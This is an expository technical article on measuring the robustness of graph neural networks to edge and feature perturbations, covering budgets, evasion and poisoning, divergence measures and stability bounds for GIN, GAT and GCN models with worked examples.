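# Measuring the robustness of graph neural networks: bounds and estimates of how far predictions can change

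## What a graph neural network computes and what counts as a change in its prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes, the edges that join them and, usually, some data about each node. Molecules, citation records, social networks and financial networks can all be represented this way, and GNNs help to predict the properties of molecules, sort documents by subject and detect fraud. These graphs usually contain errors, some of them deliberate. Günnemann points out in *Graph Neural Networks* that fraudsters create fake connections to disguise themselves from credit scoring systems, and that gene interaction networks often contain spurious edges even when nobody has tampered with them. A GNN is robust to the extent that its predictions stay the same under changes like these. Researchers have proposed many measures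 of robustness, which differ in which changes to the graph they allow and in what they count as a changed prediction.

### From a graph to a prediction

Two matrices describe a graph with $n$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. It is symmetric when edges have no direction. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of data per node. In the citation network Cora, a standard test case, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each row of $X$ has 1,433 entries that describe the words in a document.

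In node classification, the input is one graph and the model predicts a label for each node. For example, Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model all of Cora's links and features, but only 20 labeled documents from each of its seven classes, then tested it on 1,000 other documents. In graph classification, each input is a whole graph with a single label, such as a molecule that is or isn't toxic.

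Most GNNs handle both tasks by message passing. Every node starts with its own row of $X$. At each layer it collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own to form a new vector. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ for a node $v$ with neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

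After $k$ layers, a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it. In node classification, the last layer produces a vector of scores $z_v$, one per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. In graph classification, a readout step first merges the vectors of all nodes, often by adding them, and the model classifies the result.

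Architectures differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling takes a sum in which each term shrinks with the degrees of the two nodes involved (a node's degree is its number of neighbours):

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big( W^{(k)} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u^{(k-1)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}} \Big).$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as $\max(0,\cdot)$, and $\tilde d_v$ is the degree of $v$ plus one, because the GCN treats each node as its own neighbour. Some papers define the GCN differently. Xu and colleagues describe it as a plain mean over a node and its neighbours, and *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the self-connections. A theorem about "the GCN" therefore holds for the version defined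 in its paper and needs checking for the others.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues introduced, uses a plain sum followed by a small neural network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big( (1+\epsilon^{(k)})\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} \Big),$$

where $\epsilon^{(k)}$ is a fixed or learned number. They chose the sum because it preserves counts. Suppose one node has two neighbours, of types *a* and *b*, and another node has two neighbours of each type. A mean gives both nodes the same vector; a sum can tell them apart.

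The graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. In the single-head form that Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, analyse, a layer computes

$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\Big( \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u^{(k-1)} \Big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{e^{s_{vu}}}{\sum_{w \in \mathcal{N}(v)\cup\{v\}} e^{s_{vw}}},$$

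with $s_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(a^\top [W h_v^{(k-1)} \,\|\, W h_u^{(k-1)}]\big)$. The double bar joins two vectors end to end, $a$ is a learned vector, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The weights $\alpha_{vu}$ around any node sum to one. A later variant, GATv2, applies the nonlinear function before multiplying by $a$, which, as Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, explains, makes the attention more expressive.

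Suppose a node $v$ and its three neighbours all have degree 3 and carry the single feature 1. Joining $v$ to another degree-3 node $w$, whose feature is 5, raises the GCN's aggregate at $v$ from 1 to about 1.87 and the GIN's (with $\epsilon=0$) from 4 to 9, before any learned weights are applied. The GAT's aggregate goes from 1 to $1+4\alpha_{vw}$, which could be anywhere between 1 and 5 depending on the attention that $w$ receives. The GIN is not necessarily the least robust of the three, since the MLP that follows can scale its sum down again. But a bound on the effect of an edge has to take a different form for each architecture, because the effect depends on degrees in the GCN, the raw size of the neighbour's vector in the GIN, and the learned scores in the GAT.

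### How a changed graph differs from a changed image

Much of the vocabulary of robustness comes from image classification, where tiny changes to the pixels of a stop sign can make a network classify it as a speed limit sign. The network applies the same operations to the altered image as to the original. In a GNN, however, the edges are part of the operations, so changing the graph alters the model's own dynamics, as Abbahaddou and colleagues note. In the example above, adding the edge to $w$ also lowers the weight that the GCN gives to messages between $v$ and its old neighbours, from $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$ to $1/\sqrt{20}\approx 0.22$, even though the edges between them are unchanged.

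Edges are also either present or absent, so they can't be varied continuously the way a pixel's brightness can. Checking every possible change is feasible only for the smallest changes. In Cora, there are about 3.67 million ways to add or remove one edge, one for each pair of nodes, and roughly 6.7 trillion ways to alter two.

In a GIN or GAT with $L$ layers, altering an edge can change the output of every node within $L-1$ steps of either end. In a GCN, degree normalisation extends this to $L$ steps. Changing a node's features can affect outputs up to $L$ steps away in all three models. Gany and colleagues count 168 neighbours for the best-connected document in Cora. Deleting one of its links can change a two-layer GIN's output for the other 167 neighbours as well. An attacker can therefore alter a prediction without touching the target node, by changing something nearby.

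Günnemann also points out that people can see when two images show the same thing, but nobody can do this with two graphs. No algorithm removes this difficulty. A robust prediction should stay the same when a change doesn't alter the meaning of the input, so somebody has to decide in advance which changes to a graph preserve its meaning. They usually do this by limiting the number or size of the changes.

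### Perturbations and budgets

A structural perturbation adds or removes edges, and sometimes nodes. A feature perturbation changes entries of $X$. The limit on either is the perturbation budget. Günnemann gives a typical set of allowed graphs for structural changes, with features fixed:

$$\Phi(G) = \big\{ (\hat A, X) : \|A-\hat A\|_0 \le \Delta^{\text{glob}}, \ \ \|A_v-\hat A_v\|_0 \le \Delta^{\text{loc}}_v \text{ for every node } v \big\}.$$

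The symbol $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ, and $A_v$ is the row of $A$ for node $v$. The global budget limits changes across the whole graph, and the local budget limits changes at each node. Local budgets matter because ten new edges barely alter the neighbourhood of a node with 168 neighbours but make up most of the neighbourhood of a node that had two. For the same reason, some attack experiments set each target's budget according to its degree. Researchers may also require, for instance, that the altered graph keep a similar degree distribution.

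Theorems often measure the change in $A$ by a matrix norm. An undirected edge occupies two entries of $A$, so flipping $B$ edges changes $2B$ entries by one each. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the difference is therefore $\sqrt{2B}$, as Gany and colleagues state; ten flips give about 4.5. The operator norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, also depends on where the flipped edges are. It equals $\sqrt{B}$ if all $B$ edges meet at one node and 1 if no two of them share a node.

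Abbahaddou and colleagues put edges and features into a single distance,

$$d^{\alpha,\beta} = \min_P \big( \alpha \|A - P\hat A P^\top\|_2 + \beta \|X - P\hat X\|_2 \big),$$

and allow every perturbed input whose distance from the original is below a given budget. The minimum runs over all ways $P$ of renumbering the nodes, so that merely shuffling them costs nothing. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only the cost of changed features, and $\beta=0$ only that of changed structure. With both above zero, somebody has to choose how much feature change is worth one edge, and the mathematics offers no help with that choice. It is at least an honest place to put the question. In real applications the costs do differ: Günnemann suggests that changing a node's attributes may be relatively easy while injecting edges may be harder.

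Timing matters too. In an evasion setting the model is already trained, its weights $\theta$ are fixed, and only the graph it receives changes. In a poisoning setting the change comes before training, so the weights depend on it as well. For an attacker who wants to maximise some measure of damage $O$, the two problems are

$$\text{evasion:}\ \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} O\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big), \qquad \text{poisoning:}\ \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} O\big(f_{\theta^*(\hat G)}(\hat G)\big), \quad \theta^*(\hat G) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big).$$

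Poisoning is much harder to analyse because the search for a harmful change has to account for an entire training run. It is also the more natural setting for a task like Cora, where the model trains on the same graph whose nodes it then classifies.

Results for poisoning need not hold for evasion, or vice versa. Günnemann describes a poisoning experiment, from earlier work with Daniel Zügner, in which weights trained on a graph with altered edges performed badly even on the original graph. Weights trained on the original graph lost hardly any accuracy when tested on the altered one. Poisoning also makes a "change in the prediction" harder to define, because the predictions being compared come from two separately trained models. Kipf and Welling's training uses random starting weights and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), so two models trained on the same unaltered graph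 can give different predictions for some nodes.

### Three ways to measure a changed prediction

For one node, or one whole graph in graph classification, let $z$ and $p$ be the scores and probabilities on the original input, and $z'$ and $p'$ those on the perturbed input. The prediction divergence is the distance between the two outputs, and three versions of it are common.

One measure of the change is the Euclidean norm of the difference in a node's scores, $\|z-z'\|_2$. Gany and colleagues bound the Frobenius norm of the difference between two output matrices, which combines the changes at all nodes. This norm limits the change at each node but doesn't show how the change is spread across them. On Cora, a Frobenius norm of 1 could mean that one document's output moved by 1 or that all 2,708 moved by about 0.02 each.

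Another is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities, with natural logarithms:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, has no upper limit, and depends on the order of its arguments. For example, the divergence from probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to an even split is 0.082, while the divergence in the opposite direction is 0.087.

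The bluntest version only asks whether the label changed. It is the one that users notice, and accuracy depends on nothing else.

The three can give very different results, as these made-up cases show. For the two cases given as probabilities, the score change is the smallest that produces those probabilities.

| Change in the output | Euclidean change in scores | KL divergence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
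| Scores (2, 1, 0) become (12, 11, 10) | 17.3 | 0 | same |
| Probabilities (0.99, 0.01) become (0.60, 0.40) | 2.96 | 0.459 | same |
| Probabilities (0.51, 0.49) become (0.49, 0.51) | 0.057 | 0.0008 | changed |

The first case leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect the softmax output. The last case has by far the smallest change in scores and a KL divergence of almost zero, but it is the only one that changes the label, because the prediction was already close to a tie.

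Hence the importance of the margin, $m = z_c - \max_{j \ne c} z_j$, where $c$ is the predicted class. (Günnemann also uses the word for the same kind of gap in probabilities, measured from the *true* class. On that definition a misclassified node has a negative margin.) Suppose the scores move from $z$ to $z'$. The lead of class $c$ over any rival $j$ changes by the difference between two entries of $z'-z$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality such a difference is at most $\sqrt 2$ times the length of the vector. So

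$$z'_c - z'_j \;\ge\; m - \sqrt{2}\,\|z-z'\|_2,$$

and the label is safe whenever $\sqrt 2\,\|z-z'\|_2 < m$. A node with a margin of 2 keeps its label under any score change shorter than 1.41. No better constant is possible: lower the leading score by $m/2$, raise the runner-up's by $m/2$, and the result is a tie at a distance of exactly $m/\sqrt 2$.

A similar test works for KL divergence. Let $g$ be the gap between the two largest probabilities. The lead of the top class can shrink by no more than the sum of all absolute changes in probability, $\|p-p'\|_1$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, limits that sum to $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$. The label is therefore safe if

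$$\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')} < g.$$

If the top two class probabilities differ by 0.4, the predicted class stays the same for any KL divergence under 0.08, with $p$ and $p'$ in either order. This threshold is close to the best possible, since probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 can become tied at a divergence of 0.082.

A bound on the change in scores also bounds the KL divergence. Gany and colleagues prove that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the probabilities move at most half as far as the scores in Euclidean distance. The same property of softmax's derivatives implies that $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \le \tfrac14 \|z-z'\|_2^2$. The divergence can be zero for a score change of any size, as the first row of the table shows, so a bound on the divergence does not bound the change in scores.

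It is better to compare a bound on the scores with the margin directly, because converting it to a bound on KL divergence and then to a guarantee about the label loses information. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the margin test guarantees the label for score changes up to 0.60, and the KL test for changes up to 0.57. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the limits are 3.25 and 1.39. The gap between two probabilities cannot exceed one however far apart the scores are, so the KL test cannot guarantee the label for a divergence above 0.5.

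All of these quantities compare the model's output with its earlier output, without using the true labels. A model that assigns every node to the same class has zero divergence under every perturbation but is useless, so Günnemann wants any evaluation of robustness to report ordinary accuracy too.

### Proofs, attacks and samples

Once a perturbation set and a divergence $D$ are in place, there is a definite worst case,

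$$D^* = \max_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} D\big(f(G), f(\hat G)\big),$$

and in most cases nobody can compute it. What researchers have instead falls on one side of it or the other.

A proof can give an upper bound on harm, a number $U$ with $D^* \le U$ that holds for every allowed perturbation. If $D$ is the change in a node's scores and $\sqrt 2\,U$ is below the node's margin, the label stays the same throughout $\Phi(G)$. A proof that one prediction stays the same within a budget is called a certificate. Many certificates use a *lower* bound on the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin that any allowed perturbation can leave. This also bounds harm from above, because a smaller margin means greater harm.

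An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case harm, because it produces one particular $\hat G$ and the worst case is at least as bad as the harm on that $\hat G$. A single successful attack proves that a prediction is not robust, but a failed attack proves very little because a better one might have succeeded.

Suppose a node's margin is 2, a proof limits its score change to 3, and the strongest known attack achieves a change of 0.4. The proof doesn't guarantee the label, which would require a bound under 1.41, and the attack doesn't change it. Günnemann sorts predictions into robust, non-robust and unknown, and this node is unknown. He stresses that the size of the unknown group reflects the weakness of the available proofs and attacks and doesn't clearly indicate anything about the model itself. A tighter proof or a stronger attack would shrink the unknown group without any change to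 the GNN.

An estimate comes from drawing perturbations at random, running the model on each, and reporting the average divergence or the share of samples in which it exceeds some threshold. This measures typical damage, which may well be more relevant than the worst case when data is noisy. Abbahaddou and colleagues object to purely worst-case evaluations because they ignore how likely each attack is. But a sample is weak evidence about the worst case, because random perturbations often have little effect where a chosen one would have a large effect. If 1,000 random single-edge changes to Cora all leave a given document's label the same, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such changes would alter it, but that could still be some 11,000 changes.

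## Bounds derived from a model's weights and its graph

The simplest way to bound the change in a GNN's output uses only the trained weights and a few facts about the graph, such as its largest degree. The method bounds the change that the altered edges cause at each layer, bounds how much the later layers can amplify it, and adds up the results. The total is a stability bound, an upper limit on the change in the output that depends on the size of the perturbation.

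### Lipschitz constants

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest ratio of output change to input change:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq y} \frac{\|f(x)-f(y)\|}{\|x-y\|}.$$

The function $3x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 3. The function $\max(0,x)$, which many GNNs use between layers, has a constant of 1 because it never moves two numbers further apart. The function $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant over all real numbers, since its slope grows without limit. The constant for multiplication by a matrix $W$ is the operator norm $\|W\|_{op}$.

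When functions are applied in sequence, the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of their composition, but it can be much too high. Suppose $W_1$ doubles the first coordinate of a vector and halves the second, while $W_2$ halves the first and doubles the second. Both have operator norm 2, so the product rule gives a bound of 4, but applying both leaves every vector unchanged. The bound is accurate only when each step receives its input in the direction it stretches most.

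When the graph is fixed, a GNN is a function of the feature matrix $X$, and its Lipschitz constant limits how much a feature perturbation can change the output. The effect of a structural perturbation is harder to bound because it requires comparing two different functions applied to the same features.

### Following a changed edge through a GIN

Gany and colleagues make this comparison for the GIN. Let $H^{(k)}$ be the matrix whose rows are the node vectors after layer $k$, with $H^{(0)}=X$. One layer is then

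$$H^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\big(P^{(k)}H^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad P^{(k)} = (1+\epsilon^{(k)})I + A.$$

Hats mark the same quantities on the perturbed graph. The features and weights stay the same, so this is an evasion setting. The aim is to bound $\Delta_k = \|H^{(k)}-\hat H^{(k)}\|_F$, where $\Delta_0=0$.

The MLP comes first. Let $\lambda_k$ be the product of the operator norms of its weight matrices. Its biases cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, and its activation functions have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, so the MLP enlarges a difference by no more than $\lambda_k$. That leaves the difference between the two aggregated matrices. Adding and subtracting $\hat P^{(k)}H^{(k-1)}$ splits it in two:

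$$P^{(k)}H^{(k-1)} - \hat P^{(k)}\hat H^{(k-1)} = \underbrace{(A-\hat A)\,H^{(k-1)}}_{\text{change in aggregation at this layer}} + \underbrace{\hat P^{(k)}\big(H^{(k-1)}-\hat H^{(k-1)}\big)}_{\text{earlier change carried forward}}.$$

Write $\delta=\|A-\hat A\|_{op}$ for the size of the perturbation. An adjacency matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than the largest degree in its graph, so $\hat P^{(k)}$ stretches by at most $q_k = |1+\epsilon^{(k)}|+d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree in either graph. Hence

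$$\Delta_k \le \lambda_k\big(\delta\,\|H^{(k-1)}\|_F + q_k\,\Delta_{k-1}\big).$$

One unknown remains, the size of $H^{(k-1)}$. Without biases, each layer multiplies the norm of its input by at most $\lambda q$, so the norm of $H^{(k-1)}$ is at most $\|X\|_F$ times the product of those factors over the earlier layers. Substituting this limit and working through all $L$ layers gives the theorem for a GIN without biases:

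$$\|H^{(L)}-\hat H^{(L)}\|_F \;\le\; \delta\,\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\lambda_k\Big)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{L}\prod_{r\ne t} q_r\Big)\|X\|_F.$$

The sum has one term for each layer $t$ at which the altered edges can act. In each term, $\delta$ replaces that layer's $q_t$, and the other layers keep their own $q$ values. If every layer has the same $q$, the sum is $Lq^{L-1}$.

The theorem holds for perturbations of any size. For a budget of $B$ flipped edges, the bound can be computed before any attack by replacing $\delta$ with $\sqrt{2B}$ and $d_{\max}$ with the original largest degree plus $B$. Biases in the MLPs add terms that grow with $\sqrt n$. The theorem doesn't cover batch normalisation or dropout, and graph classification also requires a Lipschitz constant for the readout. If only the features change, the same steps give the simpler bound $\left(\prod_k \lambda_k q_k\right)\|X-\hat X\|_F$.

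### A three-node example

Suppose each node in the three-node path 1–2–3 has the feature 1. A GIN with two layers, unit weights and $\epsilon=0$ adds each node's value to those of its neighbours at every layer. The first layer produces $(2,3,2)$ and the second $(5,7,5)$. Deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 changes these to $(2,2,1)$ and $(4,4,1)$. The final outputs differ by $(1,3,4)$, which has Euclidean norm $\sqrt{26}\approx 5.10$.

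In the bound, deleting one edge gives $\delta=1$. The largest degree is 2, so $q=3$, and $\|X\|_F=\sqrt3$. The theorem therefore limits the change to $2\times3\times\sqrt3\approx10.39$, about twice the true change.

The split shows where the other half comes from. At the second layer, node 2 loses a value of 2 and node 3 loses a value of 3 because the edge is missing, a change of $(0,2,3)$. The second layer of the perturbed network also turns the first layer's change, $(0,1,1)$, into $(1,1,1)$. The two changes sum to $(1,3,4)$.

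| Part of the change at layer 2 | Actual size | Limit in the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,2,3)$, from the missing edge | 3.61 | 5.20 |
| $(1,1,1)$, carried forward | 1.73 | 5.20 |
| Total | 5.10 | 10.39 |

Most of the excess comes from the part of the bound that carries the first layer's change through the second. The theorem allows the second layer to triple that change, which would be possible if every node had degree 2 in the perturbed graph. The deletion leaves nodes 1 and 2 connected to each other and node 3 isolated, so aggregation over this graph can at most double a vector's norm. Using the actual operator norms of the two aggregation matrices (2.41 before the deletion and 2 after it) instead of 3 would lower the bound to 7.65. However, this requires knowing the perturbed graph or searching for the worst one, whereas a limit on degrees covers many graphs at once.

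### What attention adds

A GAT layer also multiplies the node vectors by an aggregation matrix $P^{(k)}$, whose entries are now the attention weights $\alpha_{vu}$. The same split applies, but the change in $P^{(k)}$ is no longer just $A-\hat A$. Altered edges add or remove neighbours, so the softmax runs over a different set. The attention weights also change once the first layer's output has changed, because even a node that keeps all its neighbours receives different vectors from them, which shifts its attention scores.

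Gany and colleagues limit each cause separately for a single-head GAT without biases. The attention weights around a node form a probability vector, and two probability vectors are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart. Summed over all the nodes whose neighbours change, this limits the direct effect of the edges on the attention matrix to $\sqrt2\,\|A-\hat A\|_F$ in Frobenius norm. For the shifting scores they use the softmax's Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which limits the effect to

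$$\sqrt{\tfrac{d_{\max}+1}{2}}\;\|a^{(k)}\|_2\,w_k\,\Delta_{k-1},$$

where $w_k=\|W^{(k)}\|_{op}$ and $a^{(k)}$ is the layer's attention vector.

The theorem needs one more quantity. Let $b_k$ be the length of the longest row of $X$ multiplied by $w_1\cdots w_{k-1}$. No node's vector can be longer than this when it enters layer $k$, whatever the degrees are, because attention takes a weighted average. With

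$$\gamma_k = \sqrt{2n}\,w_k b_k, \qquad g_k = w_k\Big(\sqrt{d_{\max}+1} + \sqrt{\tfrac{n(d_{\max}+1)}{2}}\; b_k\,\|a^{(k)}\|_2\, w_k\Big),$$

the bound is

$$\|H^{(L)}-\hat H^{(L)}\|_F \;\le\; \|A-\hat A\|_F \sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma_t\prod_{r=t+1}^{L} g_r.$$

Here $\gamma_t$ bounds the change that the altered edges cause at layer $t$, and $g_r$ is the factor by which layer $r$ can enlarge a change from earlier layers. The leading term of $g_r$ is better than the GIN's factor because it contains the square root of the degree instead of the degree. But $g_r$ also has a term for shifting attention, which grows with the number of nodes. For a graph with Cora's 2,708 nodes and largest degree of 168, and with $w$, $b$ and $\|a\|$ all equal to 1, the leading term is 13 and the attention term is 478.

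This bound is loose on the three-node path. Every node has the feature 1, and any weighted average of ones is 1, so a GAT with unit weights outputs $(1,1,1)$ both before and after the deletion. The true change is zero, but the bound is 16.8 for two layers and attention vectors of length 1.

Much of this excess comes from treating every altered neighbourhood as if all of its attention had moved. Gany and colleagues derive a tighter limit in the appendix to their paper. For given node vectors, let $r_v$ be the share of node $v$'s attention that went to the neighbours it has lost, and $u_v$ the share that its new neighbours receive. They prove that $v$'s attention weights change by exactly $2\max(r_v,u_v)$ in total absolute value, and so by at most $\sqrt2\max(r_v,u_v)$ in Euclidean length. If $v$ loses a neighbour that had 2% of its attention, the limit is then 0.028 instead of 1.41. Their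 theorem uses the cruder limit, so its GAT bound never falls below the diameter bound, an upper limit on the distance between any two outputs.

### The spectral origin of stability bounds

Stability bounds for GNNs grew out of graph signal processing, which studies data on a graph much as engineers study sound, by separating it into frequencies. A signal $x$ assigns one number to each node. A shift operator $S$ is a symmetric matrix that mixes each node's value with those of its neighbours, such as the adjacency matrix or the Laplacian $D-A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. A graph filter is a polynomial in $S$:

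$$H(S)\,x = \sum_k h_k S^k x.$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $S$ act as the graph's frequencies. The filter multiplies the signal's component along the $i$th eigenvector by $h(\lambda_i)=\sum_k h_k\lambda_i^k$. The function $h$ depends only on the filter's coefficients, and the graph determines the points $\lambda_i$ at which to evaluate it. Changing the graph moves those points and rotates the eigenvectors.

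Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, therefore restrict the steepness of the curve. They call a filter Lipschitz if $|h|\le1$ and $|h(\lambda_2)-h(\lambda_1)|\le C|\lambda_2-\lambda_1|$ for all pairs of values. If the operator norm of the change in $S$ is at most $\eta$, after the renumbering of nodes that makes the change smallest, they prove that

$$\|H(S)-H(\hat S)\| \le C\,(1+\mu\sqrt n)\,\eta + O(\eta^2).$$

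$\mu$ measures how misaligned the eigenvectors of $S$ are with those of the perturbation. It is at most 8, but for a graph of Cora's size that still allows a factor of up to 417.

The $O(\eta^2)$ term is negligible when the perturbation is small enough, but the theorem doesn't say how small that is. This is a serious restriction for unweighted edges. Deleting a single edge changes the adjacency matrix by an operator norm of 1, and no smaller change is possible, so we can't assume the $O(\eta^2)$ term is negligible. The bound is better suited to slow drift and errors in estimating edge weights. Gama and colleagues have these changes in mind and set crafted attacks aside.

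They also prefer to measure perturbations relative to the graph, writing the new operator as $S+ES+SE$ and taking the norm of $E$. Strong connections may then change by more than weak ones. If every edge weight grows by 1%, an eigenvalue of 0.1 moves to 0.101, but an eigenvalue of 100 moves to 101. A filter that responds only to a narrow band around 100 may no longer respond to it. Stability against relative changes therefore calls for "integral Lipschitz" filters, with $|\lambda h'(\lambda)|\le C$. These filters can vary sharply near zero but must flatten out at large eigenvalues. The bound becomes $2C(1+\mu\sqrt n)\eta$, again up to terms of order $\eta^2$. The factor containing $n$ disappears if the perturbation is close to a uniform rescaling.

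A flat curve cannot tell large eigenvalues apart, so a linear filter has to give up either stability or detail at those frequencies. Gama and colleagues argue that a GNN can have both, because the nonlinear function after each filter spreads some of the signal to lower frequencies, where stable filters can pick it up. This is an argument in favour of the architecture, and their bound for it is much less flattering. With $L$ layers, $F$ features in each hidden layer, and filters that each have stability constant $c$, the limit is

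$$c\,L\,F^{L-1}\eta + O(\eta^2).$$

For 64 features, the factor $LF^{L-1}$ is 128 with two layers and 12,288 with three. The paper calls the bound quite loose, but its experiment supports the theory's conclusion about which filters are more stable. The experiment used a single-layer GNN with 64 features to predict users' ratings of *Star Wars* from their ratings of other films. Adding a training penalty to keep the filters integral Lipschitz made the outputs move less when the graph changed, without reducing accuracy. The typical error was 0.83 rating points with the penalty and 0.84 without.

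*Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Testa, Battiloro and colleagues, 2023) gives a smaller but less rigorous bound by estimating how each altered edge changes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Laplacian. To first order, removing the edge between nodes $s$ and $t$ lowers eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $(u_i(s)-u_i(t))^2$, where $u_i$ is the matching eigenvector. Edges across which the eigenvectors vary most therefore matter most, and in a graph with dense clusters these are the edges between clusters. The output bound adds up such contributions over the altered edges and can be computed without analysing the perturbed graph.

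Testa and colleagues derive this for one layer with one Lipschitz filter, a graph whose eigenvalues all differ, and changes to only a small share of the edges. They tested it on 50 synthetic two-cluster graphs, removing up to 10 edges (6% of the total) and averaging over 1,000 random perturbations of each graph. Their bound was well below that of Gama and colleagues and stayed above the measured changes. But the formulas for the eigenvalues are approximations, so the bound is not a strict guarantee. On the three-node path, where the deletion removes half the edges, the formulas give new eigenvalues of 0, 0.5 and 1.5, while the correct values are 0, 0 and 2.

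In another experiment, they trained a network to classify graphs by the number of edges between clusters and then altered up to 20 edges. Accuracy fell quickly when the edges ran between clusters and hardly at all when they lay inside one. This fits the theory, but the drop is not necessarily all due to fragility. In this task, altering edges between clusters can change a graph's correct class, in which case the prediction should change too.

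### Normalised aggregation

The GCN's neighbour weights $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, where $d_u$ is the degree of node $u$, form a symmetric matrix $\tilde A$ whose eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$, so multiplying a vector by $\tilde A$ never makes it longer, however many neighbours the nodes have. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring* (Kenlay, Thanou and Dong, 2020) uses this property to derive a bound that doesn't assume the perturbation is small.

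The proof starts from a known lemma about powers of symmetric matrices. If two such matrices have operator norms of at most $M$ and differ by $E$, their $l$th powers differ by at most $l\,M^{l-1}\|E\|_{op}$. This bound has the same form as the GIN's $Lq^{L-1}$. With $M=1$ the exponential factor disappears, and a polynomial filter with coefficients $\theta_k$ changes by at most $\sum_k k|\theta_k|\,\|E\|_{op}$. The same researchers had earlier proved a similar result with a more elaborate proof. For the filter $\lambda^2$, the new proof reduces the constant from 6.75 to 2.

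For a GCN with $L$ layers, the layer-by-layer argument gives

$$\|H^{(L)}-\hat H^{(L)}\|_F \le L\,\|E\|_{op}\,\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W^{(k)}\|_{op}\Big)\|X\|_F,$$

where $E$ is now the change in $\tilde A$. Degrees no longer appear as a factor at every layer, but they do affect the size of $E$. In a GIN, deleting any one edge gives $\delta=1$. In a GCN, an edge between two well-connected nodes has a small entry in $\tilde A$, and removing it barely changes the degrees of its ends.

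Kenlay and colleagues make this explicit for double edge rewiring, which replaces two edges $(u,v)$ and $(u',v')$ with $(u,u')$ and $(v,v')$ and so leaves every degree as it was. They limit the operator norm of $E$ by its largest row sum of absolute values and obtain

$$\|E\|_{op} \le \max_u \frac{2R_u}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(s_u+1)}}.$$

Here $R_u$ is the number of rewirings that involve node $u$, and $s_u$ is the smallest degree among the neighbours it loses or gains. The upper bound is 0.5 for one rewiring among nodes of degree 3, and 0.02 for one among nodes of degree 99. It grows in proportion to the number of edges rewired around one node. So a GCN is stable when the changes fall on well-connected nodes and are spread across the graph. The upper bound doesn't imply that a GCN is less stable when the changes fall on poorly connected nodes, but a lower bound supports this, because $\|E\|_{op}$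 is at least as large as the largest entry of $E$, and deleting an edge between two poorly connected nodes produces a large entry.

Rewiring is a narrow class of change. *Robustness analysis of graph-based machine learning* (Kenlay, 2022) also covers ordinary edge additions and deletions, in a chapter that matches the earlier paper *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* (2021). It bounds the change in the normalised Laplacian, which has no self-connections. The limit for each node has separate parts for deleted edges, added edges, and remaining edges whose weights change because a degree has changed. When every node has degree $d$, deleting one edge gives a limit of $2/d$ on the operator norm of the change. The theorem requires that no node's degree doubles and that no node ends up isolated, so it doesn't apply to the three-node path, where the deletion isolates node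 3.

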